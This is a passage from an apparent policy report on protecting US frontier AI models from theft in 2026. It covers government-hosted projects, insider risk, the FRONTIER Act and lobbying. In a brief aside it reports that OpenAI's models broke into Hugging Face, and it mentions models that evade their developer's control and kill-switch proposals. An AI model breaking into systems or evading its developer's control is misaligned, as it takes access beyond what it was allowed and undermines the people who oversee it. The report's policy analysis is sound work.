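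### Will companies keep telling the government what they find?

Both episodes began with information that companies had reason to withhold. If companies expect a report to lead to a ban or an open-ended pause, some will report less. Suppose a company finds a promising attack on a common cipher, and reporting it would bring a two-month pause that costs $100 million. If the company stays silent, it has a one-in-five chance of being found out by the government and losing contracts worth $300 million, an expected cost of $60 million. On these invented figures, staying silent is cheaper. If a published rule limited such pauses to two weeks, reporting would cost about $23 million and would be the cheaper choice.

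A company can also avoid having to report a dangerous ability by skipping the tests that would reveal it. The government would then learn less, and so would the company's own security staff, who need to know which projects deserve the strictest protection.

The evidence so far is mildly reassuring. Private talks with the NSA about cryptography continued for months after Anthropic lost its models in June, and Altman publicly defended the government's role. These companies have other reasons to cooperate, including contracts and a wish to shape the rules. It is too early to know whether they would voluntarily disclose their next discovery after a two-month pause.

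A loss of trust would be especially harmful to protection against theft. The state laws do not cover thefts that have hurt nobody, so Washington depends largely on companies to report break-ins voluntarily. A company that fears a sudden ban on its best model may investigate a break-in without reporting it.

Congress could give the executive branch a temporary power to stop a release or a line of research at once. Officials would have to give the company written reasons within a few days and persuade a judge to extend the halt beyond two weeks. This would keep most of the speed and remove much of the arbitrariness. The Center for American Progress has proposed something similar, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The main difficulty is that court review might be weaker in practice than on paper, because judges know little about frontier AI and tend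 to defer to the government on national security.

Such a law could also let a company end a pause by improving its defences. No restriction made public in 2026 is known to have included this option. In the cryptography case, the company might have to move its findings to an isolated network, limit access to a short list of researchers and withstand an NSA test attack. The company would then have a strong reason to do the work quickly, and the officials who reportedly feared Chinese theft would get better protection in return for letting the research resume.

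## Proposals to host or run frontier AI development under government security

A government could move a company's research to a site that the government guards, instead of telling the company how to protect it. It could host the company at a national laboratory, run a joint project with companies and allied governments, or take over the work, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The more of the work the government takes on, the more control it has over both security and the models.

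| Arrangement | Who controls the models | Who guards the work | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private work on a government site | The company | The site's own security staff | OpenAI models running at Los Alamos |
| Joint project | Government and companies, by agreement | The government's security agencies | The F-35 fighter programme |
| State-run project | The government | The military and intelligence agencies | The wartime Manhattan Project |

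### Commercial AI at the nuclear laboratories

The US Energy Department already works with AI companies at its national laboratories, three of which look after the country's nuclear weapons. In *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, a post for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jacob Wentz wrote that the laboratories have supercomputers that can simulate nuclear reactions and decades of scientific data, while AI companies are running short of good training data. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Congress gave the department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry.

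In November 2025 President Trump expanded this into a national programme, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, secure cloud services and scientific data. The department must also set strict cybersecurity rules for outside partners and "the highest standards of vetting" for anyone who uses the platform. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others were contributing tools and computing credits to the mission's consortium.

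These partnerships do little to protect the companies' own models. The vetting covers people who use the government's resources, so an engineer who works only at company headquarters doesn't have to pass it. The company also keeps the original of any model running at a laboratory, so the laboratory's copy is one more that could be stolen. A company would gain real protection only if it moved a model to the guarded site and kept no copy elsewhere.

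Wentz mainly warns that commercial AI and nuclear research could become a shared target. The classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but much of the research around them uses less restricted networks and cloud tools, which AI companies would share. In these "grey zones", an intruder looking for commercial secrets could also learn something about nuclear work. For example, if a spy stole training data from a network that also carried unclassified simulations of ageing weapons materials, officials could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack on American nuclear forces, and retaliate. Wentz thinks this danger would deter some attackers but raise the risk of escalation if one went ahead.

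If a laboratory is too well defended, attackers can steal from one of its partners instead. Wentz pointed to Silk Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that has used stolen access keys and cloud accounts to collect sensitive data. He recommended keeping the most sensitive data at the laboratories and checking the identity of everyone who joins the data-sharing network.

His argument is plausible, but it is a stronger argument against shared networks than against the Energy Department as a host. The department could provide guards, vetting and experience with secure buildings at a separate site where nobody does nuclear research. The company would then lose easy access to the laboratories' data and supercomputers, which was its reason for wanting the partnership.

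### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024, published online in July 2025) proposed that the United States, its allies and leading companies jointly build the computing clusters for training frontier models. Possible members include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, along with chip firms such as Nvidia and TSMC and developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Allies could help pay for the clusters, which Belfield expected to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and they control much of the supply chain for advanced chips.

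The US government would make the main decisions. It would inform or consult allies and companies, which could leave but would probably have no vote. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run their physical, cyber and personnel security. Belfield compared the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' financial contributions affected how much technology they received and how early they got the aircraft. He acknowledged that the programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

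The partnership would begin with a pilot that trained one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the members would build larger clusters and eventually absorb the remaining private projects. At that stage, chipmakers might sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership for a set period. A company that could not buy the chips elsewhere would have little choice but to join, so membership in a voluntary project could become nearly compulsory.

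Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven criteria. The allied project came first on five, including legitimacy and peacefulness, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are one author's judgement, but the security ranking makes sense because each country that joins adds people who know the secrets.

Belfield suggested that the partnership could either serve its models to all members from a central system or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Suppose a guarded site has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year. If eight allies each hold a copy at an equally secure site, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft from the nine sites is about 17%. A central service avoids the added risk, but the allies would need American permission to use a model they had helped to pay for.

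The Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* describes an agreement that makes Japan the Genesis Mission's first international partner. The mission applies AI to scientific research, so the agreement is still far from a joint project to train frontier models.

### May a company turn away foreigners?

Belfield thought companies were unlikely to adopt the top security levels on their own, partly for legal reasons. Many government sites require staff to be citizens and to have no close relatives in hostile countries. He wrote that a private employer in the United States cannot discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it to.

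The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* forbids employers with more than three staff from hiring or firing based on citizenship status, but it protects only certain groups, mainly citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and recent permanent residents. This rule would not stop a company from rejecting an engineer on a temporary work visa because she is not a citizen. A company may also prefer a citizen to an equally qualified foreigner, but it may not hire only citizens, because that would exclude refugees and permanent residents. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act’s Anti-Discrimination Provision* uses a citizens-only policy as its example of what the law prohibits.

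A separate ban on discrimination by national origin also covers engineers on visas. A company that rejected everyone born in China would violate it, and one that rejected everyone with family there might well too. This is a serious obstacle to screening because foreign intelligence services can exploit family ties.

Belfield is right that the government can lift the restriction on screening workers by citizenship. A company may screen them if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General decides that it is essential for doing business with an agency. An informal request doesn't qualify, so the sort of pressure the US government applied in 2026 would not protect a company from a complaint. A formal contract could protect it, which gives companies a practical reason to prefer a joint project to tightening security alone.

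The citizenship rule covers recruitment, hiring and firing, but doesn't explicitly cover which existing employees may work on a project. So a company probably has more freedom to restrict one sensitive team by citizenship than its whole workforce, although other discrimination laws may apply to how it assigns staff.

### A national superintelligence project

The most detailed plan for a government-led project comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) considers how the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all tasks, without letting China steal or sabotage it. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over 12 months, including former special forces operators, intelligence officers and AI researchers. They concluded that the Chinese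 government had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. Most of their sources are anonymous and they blacked out parts of the text, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

Harris and Harris give sabotage more weight than it has in RAND's scales. Former special forces operators who inspected a data centre told them that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility for at least six months. A fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Sabotage could also lead to theft, because a project that lost its secure building would have to stop or move to a less secure one. Harris and Harris therefore argue that a country in a race cannot protect its weights without also protecting the building from attack.

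Harris and Harris would build new data centres far from cities, where spies would find it harder to watch or listen unnoticed. The servers would stand away from the walls so that fewer of their radio signals could be picked up outside. American factories would make as many of the parts as possible. ASPEED, a Taiwanese firm, makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep working when the server is off. Staff would accept continuous monitoring, including inspection of their personal phones and laptops. Harris and Harris also want a counterintelligence team to run operations against foreign spies and disrupt China's own AI projects.

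Harris and Harris do not want officials to manage the research. The Energy Department would probably supervise the project, but most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could manage such fast-moving work day to day. Private investors would pay for better models and earn returns from those that were safe to sell, while the government would pay for security and oversight. Costs are divided this way because development is so expensive. Harris and Harris cited forecasts that large cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, 2,000 times what Congress gave the Energy Department for its work with industry. Belfield also thought full nationalisation unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance.

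To deal with the hiring problem, Harris and Harris proposed an executive order authorising AI companies to hire and dismiss people on the basis of background checks. That may not be enough, because the exception in the law covers citizenship tests that an order requires, not ones it allows. A president also cannot repeal Congress's ban on national-origin discrimination.

### How many people must work behind the fence?

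AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes defences much like those in the SL5 Task Force's standard, including the two-person approval that the NSA adopted after Edward Snowden leaked its files.

The article and the Gladstone plan differ on how many researchers such rules should cover. Nevo told AI Frontiers that SL5 would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models. Harris and Harris would require clearance for everyone on the project. Researchers had told them that a ten-minute conversation could give a rival an idea that makes its model training ten times more efficient.

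The disagreement is mostly about what needs protecting. A sealed room for 30 people may be enough to protect the model weights, but several hundred colleagues outside it could still talk about new methods. A government that mainly fears the theft of ideas would have to restrict far more people, and more of them would quit.

Neither approach solves the security risk from outside users. Nevo said there was no reliable way to stop people from extracting sensitive information from an AI system connected to the internet. This is a problem for the Gladstone plan, in which investors earn their returns from selling models. The project could sell weaker models and keep the best ones inside, but investors might then pay less.

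### What the atomic spies show

Los Alamos, the secret town where scientists designed the atomic bomb, had many of these protections. It did not appear on maps, the authorities monitored communication with the outside world, and staff could discuss their work only with close colleagues. The Soviet Union still obtained secrets from the project. According to Belfield, the most important Soviet spy was perhaps Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, but several Americans, such as the Rosenbergs and the Greenglasses, were also atomic spies.

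The case shows that fences and background checks may not stop a trusted insider. Citizenship is also a poor test of loyalty, since a rule admitting only Americans would have excluded Fuchs but not the American spies. Belfield's partnership would have to take the risk from insiders seriously, because it would bring in many people whom another government had vetted.

The case doesn't show that the security was useless, because nobody knows how many other spies it kept out or how much more the project would have lost in an ordinary city. The case is also a poor guide to how quickly a thief would profit from stolen AI. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium and build a bomb, which it did not test until 1949, while stolen weights would work as soon as the thief loaded them onto suitable computers.

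A modern project would also be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project was in 1943. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the new project's power consumption would give it away. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

### Lost researchers and slower work

A government site would provide armed guards with legal powers, as well as vetting and counterintelligence that companies cannot buy. But its strict rules would drive away some of the people whose work it is meant to protect.

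A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at frontier companies were born abroad, and that many were Chinese nationals. Suppose a project wants 400 researchers, 240 of them foreign nationals. If it can clear all 160 Americans and a third of the foreign nationals, it has 240 candidates. If one in ten of those candidates refuses to move to a remote site, 216 are left, little more than half the number it wanted. Some of the other 184 would join competitors. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather work at a start-up than live in rural North Dakota.

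Harris and Harris replied that many researchers see this work as a calling and would put up with the inconvenience. They also proposed expanding an existing scheme that gives foreign experts limited access to national laboratories. Expanding the scheme would help, but researchers calling their work a calling is weak evidence that they would accept years of surveillance. Nevo's answer is more convincing where the aim is to protect weights. If only 30 of the 400 need the strictest rules, the project can choose people it is able to clear for those roles and leave the rest where they are.

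The security rules would also slow down those who stayed. Harris and Harris argued that speed is worthless without security, since China would get the results as well. That holds only if China steals nearly everything immediately. Otherwise, the delay could shrink the lead over China more than the thefts would. Harris and Harris recognised this risk and recommended that the government help pay for tools that make secure work less cumbersome.

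### Who controls the project?

A national project would give a few officials control of the most capable models. Harris and Harris warned that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Good security concentrates power further because it requires that few people know the most important secrets.

Belfield pointed out that the Manhattan Project kept some of its funding secret from the Cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and that the public never debated whether to build or use the bomb. He added that secrecy can lead to bad decisions. During the Cold War, it contributed to false alarms in Washington about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", which encouraged an arms race.

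If the Pentagon had also controlled Anthropic's data centre during their contract dispute, it could have threatened to stop the company's research altogether. Such fears apply to any administration, and the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control on principle.

Supporters reply that private companies concentrate power too. Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that the technology cannot be left to "oligarchs". Harris and Harris quoted company researchers who distrusted their own leaders. They proposed that a national project require several leaders to approve major decisions, let researchers speak directly to the overseers, and give whistleblowers legal protection. In Belfield's partnership, allies and companies could also object or withdraw.

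These checks would help, but some are fragile. A president could replace the leaders who must approve a decision, and an ally that can only object or leave could not block one. Rules written into law before the project began, with inspectors who report to Congress, would be harder to remove. A classified project would probably shut out most of the academics, journalists and independent testers who can study commercial models today, and inspectors with security clearances could not fully replace them.

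### Would rivals sabotage the project, or race against it?

A rival that expected to lose the race could accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to stop the project by force or threats. Belfield thought an allied project would alarm China less than a purely American one, because the United States would struggle to prepare a surprise attack with so many partners involved. The partnership could also reassure China by sharing edited results of its safety tests.

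Harris and Harris expected China to respond to a national project by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort, but they argued that it would do both even if the companies carried on alone. As evidence, they cited a Chinese plan to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They valued it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower prices in China, although press reports usually put it at $137 billion.

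The reply is persuasive about spying, which is already happening and would be harder at a guarded site. It is less persuasive about a race, because a large investment doesn't show that China is already going as fast as it can. It also doesn't justify American attacks on Chinese AI projects, which would give China a new reason to retaliate. Harris and Harris consider such operations essential to protecting the American project, but the United States could guard a data centre and vet its staff without sabotaging Chinese projects.

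## Political incentives to leave security to the companies

In early December 2026, American AI companies still had no general duty under federal law to protect their models from theft. Congress had told the Pentagon to write security terms for its AI suppliers, and the White House had relied on offers, letters and requests. Lawmakers may gain too little from passing a broader law, or they may not think the country needs one.

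Lawmakers have written many bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the most developed one, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows no step beyond the bill's referral to committee. As of September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

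The most likely late exception was the annual defence bill. The 8 December version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was not yet law. It also included a water projects act and a forestry act, so an AI measure could pass in the same way.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much from the state laws but is stricter about theft. Most of its requirements apply to "large" developers, which over three years have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill would therefore cover a young company that the state laws mostly exempt because it sells little.

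A large developer would have to write, publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for "nonpublic model weights". Unlike in the states, a federal official, the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the framework, and would have 180 days to issue them. The bill does not say how strong a company's defences must be, so that would depend on the under secretary, who might demand SL3 or SL4 or might only ask companies to describe their defences.

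The bill would also close the gap in the state laws on reporting theft. A company would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of discovering that its weights had been stolen or accessed without authorisation, even if nobody had been hurt. The clause covers any unauthorised access, so officials might receive many trivial reports.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it lasts. At that rate, one violation would have to last 300 days before the fines equaled the $300 million that proper security would cost Larch in the earlier example. Daily fines are still a stronger incentive than a single fine of $1 million.

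The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed outside assessor. At least twice a year, the assessor would judge whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for its models' benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. The bill counts risks from how a company stores a model, so an assessor could arguably fault a company for protecting its weights poorly, since a thief might use them to harm others.

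The bill has two weaknesses on security. It does not require the framework to cover algorithmic insights, and it would let the under secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers could train equally capable models with fewer operations and so fall outside the law.

### What the other proposals would do about theft

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Cybersecurity Dive reported that this draft would have federal auditors examine how companies protect model weights and would renew the law that shields companies when they share warnings. Other members of Congress and two AI companies have also made proposals.

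| Proposal in 2026 | Who would run it | What it would add on security |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft | Commerce Department, through CAISI | Companies publish how they protect weights; federal auditors examine the protection |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | Tests of advanced models for dangers such as loss of control |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Department of Homeland Security | A "kill switch" in powerful models and power to order shutdowns |
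| Senate bill on military AI | Pentagon | Reporting duties and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | A compulsory evaluation before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce Department | Provisions on companies' security protocols; outside evaluations |

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills, and neither description includes a duty to prevent theft. A kill switch is of little use once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model on other computers and remove the switch. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reported on the military bill in October.

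OpenAI's plan from June would require companies to submit new models to CAISI before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a company could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The evaluation would mainly test a model's capabilities, so a company with poor security could pass.

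Most of these proposals address what a model might do rather than who might steal it. Recent events help explain why. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That break-in was public and easy to describe, whereas lawmakers would have nothing to respond to if a spy quietly copied a file.

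### Why a prevented theft wins no votes

Voters notice when a law delays a product or raises its price, but nobody can show them a theft that the law prevented. Even a successful theft may stay secret, because the thief has reason to hide it and no federal law generally requires the victim to announce it.

Suppose a security law would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a theft that does $100 billion of damage, from 10% to 5%. It would prevent an average of $5 billion of damage a year, more than it costs. But suppose only one theft in five becomes public, and a senator faces re-election in two years. The law would lower the chance of a public theft before the election from about 4% to about 2%. The senator would face two years of complaints about cost in return for a small reduction in the risk of blame. These figures are invented, but the senator would have even less reason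 to support the law if fewer thefts became public.

The election of November 2026 fits this pattern. AI was a newly prominent issue, but candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Voters can see these effects at home. The electricity industry also went decades without binding standards, which Congress passed only after a blackout that millions of people noticed.

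California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws even though security is invisible, but those laws mostly require disclosure, which costs little. The EU went further by requiring "adequate" security, perhaps partly because most of the companies that will pay for it are American.

### What the companies want

The cost of a security law would fall on a few companies, while its benefits would be spread thinly over everyone else. The companies therefore have much more reason to pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Few citizens would give even $10 to a campaign for better-guarded model weights. But if a strict law would cost the industry $1 billion a year, spending $100 million for a one-in-five chance of stopping it would be worthwhile, because the expected saving in the first year alone is $200 million.

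In the 2026 midterms, however, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. Transformer also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore weak evidence that voters want stricter security, but they should reassure lawmakers who feared that the industry could easily end their careers.

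The companies also disagree among themselves. A company that wants to spend more on security may ask for a law that binds its competitors too, but it will oppose a rule that applies only to itself or that officials can change without warning.

Anthropic's position reflects both motives. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory tests of models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared government to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Two days after the Axios article, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its newest models.

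In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. Critics thought it would do more to protect the company from the government than to protect the public from AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. If a government inspector found a model's weights badly protected, the government therefore could not block the model unless one of these disasters was imminent.

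The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators would need no licence and that the department could never set standards for them. AI companies could then choose the most lenient evaluator. But Hashim also thought parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, including the provisions on companies' security protocols. A lawmaker who cares mostly about theft might want to adopt only those provisions.

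*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described a company on the defensive. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised changes. In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, calling for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies and government power to block risky training. It also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. An evaluator inside a company might notice weak security, but these proposals are mainly about dangerous models and the speed of research.

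### Is this regulatory capture?

David Sacks, who had objected to the first version of the June order, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes a regulator that comes to serve the companies it regulates, for instance by writing rules that keep out new competitors.

Strict security rules could favor larger companies, because much of the cost of security is fixed. If a guarded site and its staff cost $300 million a year, that is 5% of revenue for a company that earns $6 billion and 60% for one that earns $500 million. The larger company might welcome a rule requiring them even if it prevented no thefts.

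The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers and exempts a start-up from most of its other duties until the start-up has spent $1 billion. A new company would still have to report thefts, but that is a small burden. The objection would be much stronger against a rule that required SL5 from everyone with a capable model, whatever their size.

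Companies can also capture a law by making it weak. A mild federal law that overrode stricter state laws could leave the big companies with fewer duties than they would otherwise have. Anthropic's draft is more open to this criticism than its November plan. The risk of capture is a good reason for Congress to examine who would pay under each clause and who helped to write it, but it doesn't justify having no law, since every company, large or small, would then set its own standard.

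### The White House keeps its freedom to act

A president with no statute to follow can decide each case separately. In September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to Roll Call. The same week, House Speaker Mike Johnson said he and Trump were "summoning" the leaders of AI companies to a meeting.

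The FRONTIER Act would restrict this freedom. The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, but it would have to give its reasons and, if the company asked for a hearing, justify the order there. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the department made a fresh finding. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The department would also have to state what would end the suspension, so a company might get it lifted by improving its defences.

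A law would also benefit the White House by giving its orders a clear legal basis under the FRONTIER Act, whereas the export-control letter to Anthropic rested on doubtful authority. A president who wanted to be confident of winning in court might prefer the law, but the administration's conduct suggests that it values discretion more. The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about the testing framework. They may have good security reasons, but secrecy also lets them avoid explaining why two companies were treated differently.

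The administration also argues publicly that regulation threatens America's lead in AI. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says that companies must be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" if America is to keep that lead. The plan's proposed measures against theft were mostly voluntary, such as a centre for sharing warnings and technical standards for secure data centres. Johnson made the argument explicitly about China in September, when he said that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its edge. But a security law would not have to halt development, and one that stopped Chinese spies from copying American models would help preserve that edge.

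### The price of overriding state laws

AI companies would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws, and many Republicans agree. A federal law can do this by preempting, or overriding, state laws on the same subject. Supporters of strict rules know how much the companies want preemption, so they refuse to agree to it without substantial concessions in return.

An earlier Senate draft would have barred state AI laws for ten years. Amodei called this too long and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The White House later proposed that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens", and argued that states should not regulate AI development. States would keep general laws on fraud, children and consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to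 preempt states*.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, companies would have accepted federal duties. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Basumallik and colleagues called it the best federal attempt so far but wanted Congress to reject it unless the sponsors narrowed the preemption and strengthened federal powers.

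The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier models. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue companies that break the federal law.

The states would give up little protection against theft, because their present laws require little. They would lose more by giving up the chance to adopt stronger rules later. For example, New York's new office might close the reporting gap by itself, and another state might require test attacks. If the under secretary then wrote weak federal rules, companies could be left with no stronger duties under state law. Congress could reduce this risk by writing a minimum security level into the law, or by letting the states act again if the federal rules were late.

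The dispute has helped delay all the bills, including the parts that few people oppose. Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, asked in September whether the two parties could agree at all. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but its text was not public and he was unsure it would gain support.

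### Which department gets the job?

The bills would also put different departments in charge. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. The president had already given the NSA the main role in June. Whichever department is chosen would gain staff, money and access to the companies, and the others would be left with less.

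Trahan said the FRONTIER Act would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", not inside the national security agencies. Openness suits published standards and fines, but the NSA knows far more about foreign spies than Commerce does, so a law that limited its role would lose some of the government's most useful expertise. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a Center for a New American Security report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommended that CAISI lead on AI risks, with enough money to do so, and that a separate working group coordinate national security questions.

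There is clearer public evidence that lawmakers and companies favour particular agencies than that agencies fight each other. An agency still has reasons to prefer helping companies over enforcing rules. If a theft follows after an agency has only advised a company, the company gets most of the blame, but if the agency has inspected and approved the company's defences, reporters will ask what the inspectors missed. Inspection also takes more staff. An agency that must ask Congress for every new post may reasonably settle for partnerships, especially while it doesn't know whether it will keep the role.

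Congress has similar divisions. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so either chair can delay it.

### Do officials simply think the risk is small?

Officials might not want a law even if their incentives were different, because they might sincerely believe that companies already protect themselves well enough. Johnson said of the AI companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate". Trump called the recent warnings about AI a "hoax". There is also no public case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closely guarded frontier model, and the leading companies have been improving their security without being legally required to.

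Johnson, however, was answering warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. A person can reject that idea and still worry about Chinese spies. The administration seems worried about theft. It accused Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, and officials reportedly asked for the pause in cryptography research because they feared that China would steal the results.

It is harder to refute an official who thinks the threat is serious but expects the companies' self-interest, together with help from the NSA, to deal with it. That expectation is more reasonable for SL3 than for SL5, which mostly benefits people outside the company. Egan and colleagues similarly concluded that companies lack both the expertise and the commercial incentive to manage national security risks in general. They also warned that voluntary information sharing would probably become inadequate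 as it became more burdensome for companies.

The FRONTIER Act may also have stalled simply because nobody with power made it a priority. Congress passes few laws on any subject, and the bill was less than five months old in early December. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, expected no vote in the autumn because time was short and other bills had priority. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that week, despite heavy news coverage of the subject.

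These explanations overlap, since people find it easier to believe arguments that suit them. The incentives better explain the form of the government's action than the absence of a law. Officials intervened often, mostly by methods that set no general rule and left no one with a vote to defend. Had they thought the risk trivial, they would have done little in public or private.

Congressional leaders' response to a secret theft would help to separate the two accounts. If classified evidence of the theft persuaded them to support a security law, sincere doubt about the risk would probably have been the main obstacle. If they acted only after newspapers reported the theft, pressure from voters would have mattered more.

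### What could change in 2027

The politics will change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. They would start with some support, since Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, has cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party is doing on AI. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. On the same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. Such a law could make companies take into account more of the damage that thieves do with a stolen model, but victims would first have to discover which model the thieves had used.

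Even with a new majority, the main obstacle is Trump's veto, which takes two-thirds of both houses to override. According to Transformer, the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but it would still need the president's signature. Supporters could try to put security rules in the next defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. This would also avoid a separate vote on AI, but the rules might then cover only companies that sell to the military.

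The companies' requests make it harder to argue that regulation would ruin them. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, Axios reported. Their support proves little about security until they accept a specific duty, because a chief executive can support rules in general while the company's lobbyists get the clause on test attacks removed.

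The encryption discoveries may do more than any of these statements to make lawmakers worry about theft, because they involve a specific secret. "China could steal a method for attacking bank encryption" is easier to explain to a voter than a table of security levels. But the discoveries could just as easily lead to a narrow law on cryptography that didn't change the security of ordinary model weights.

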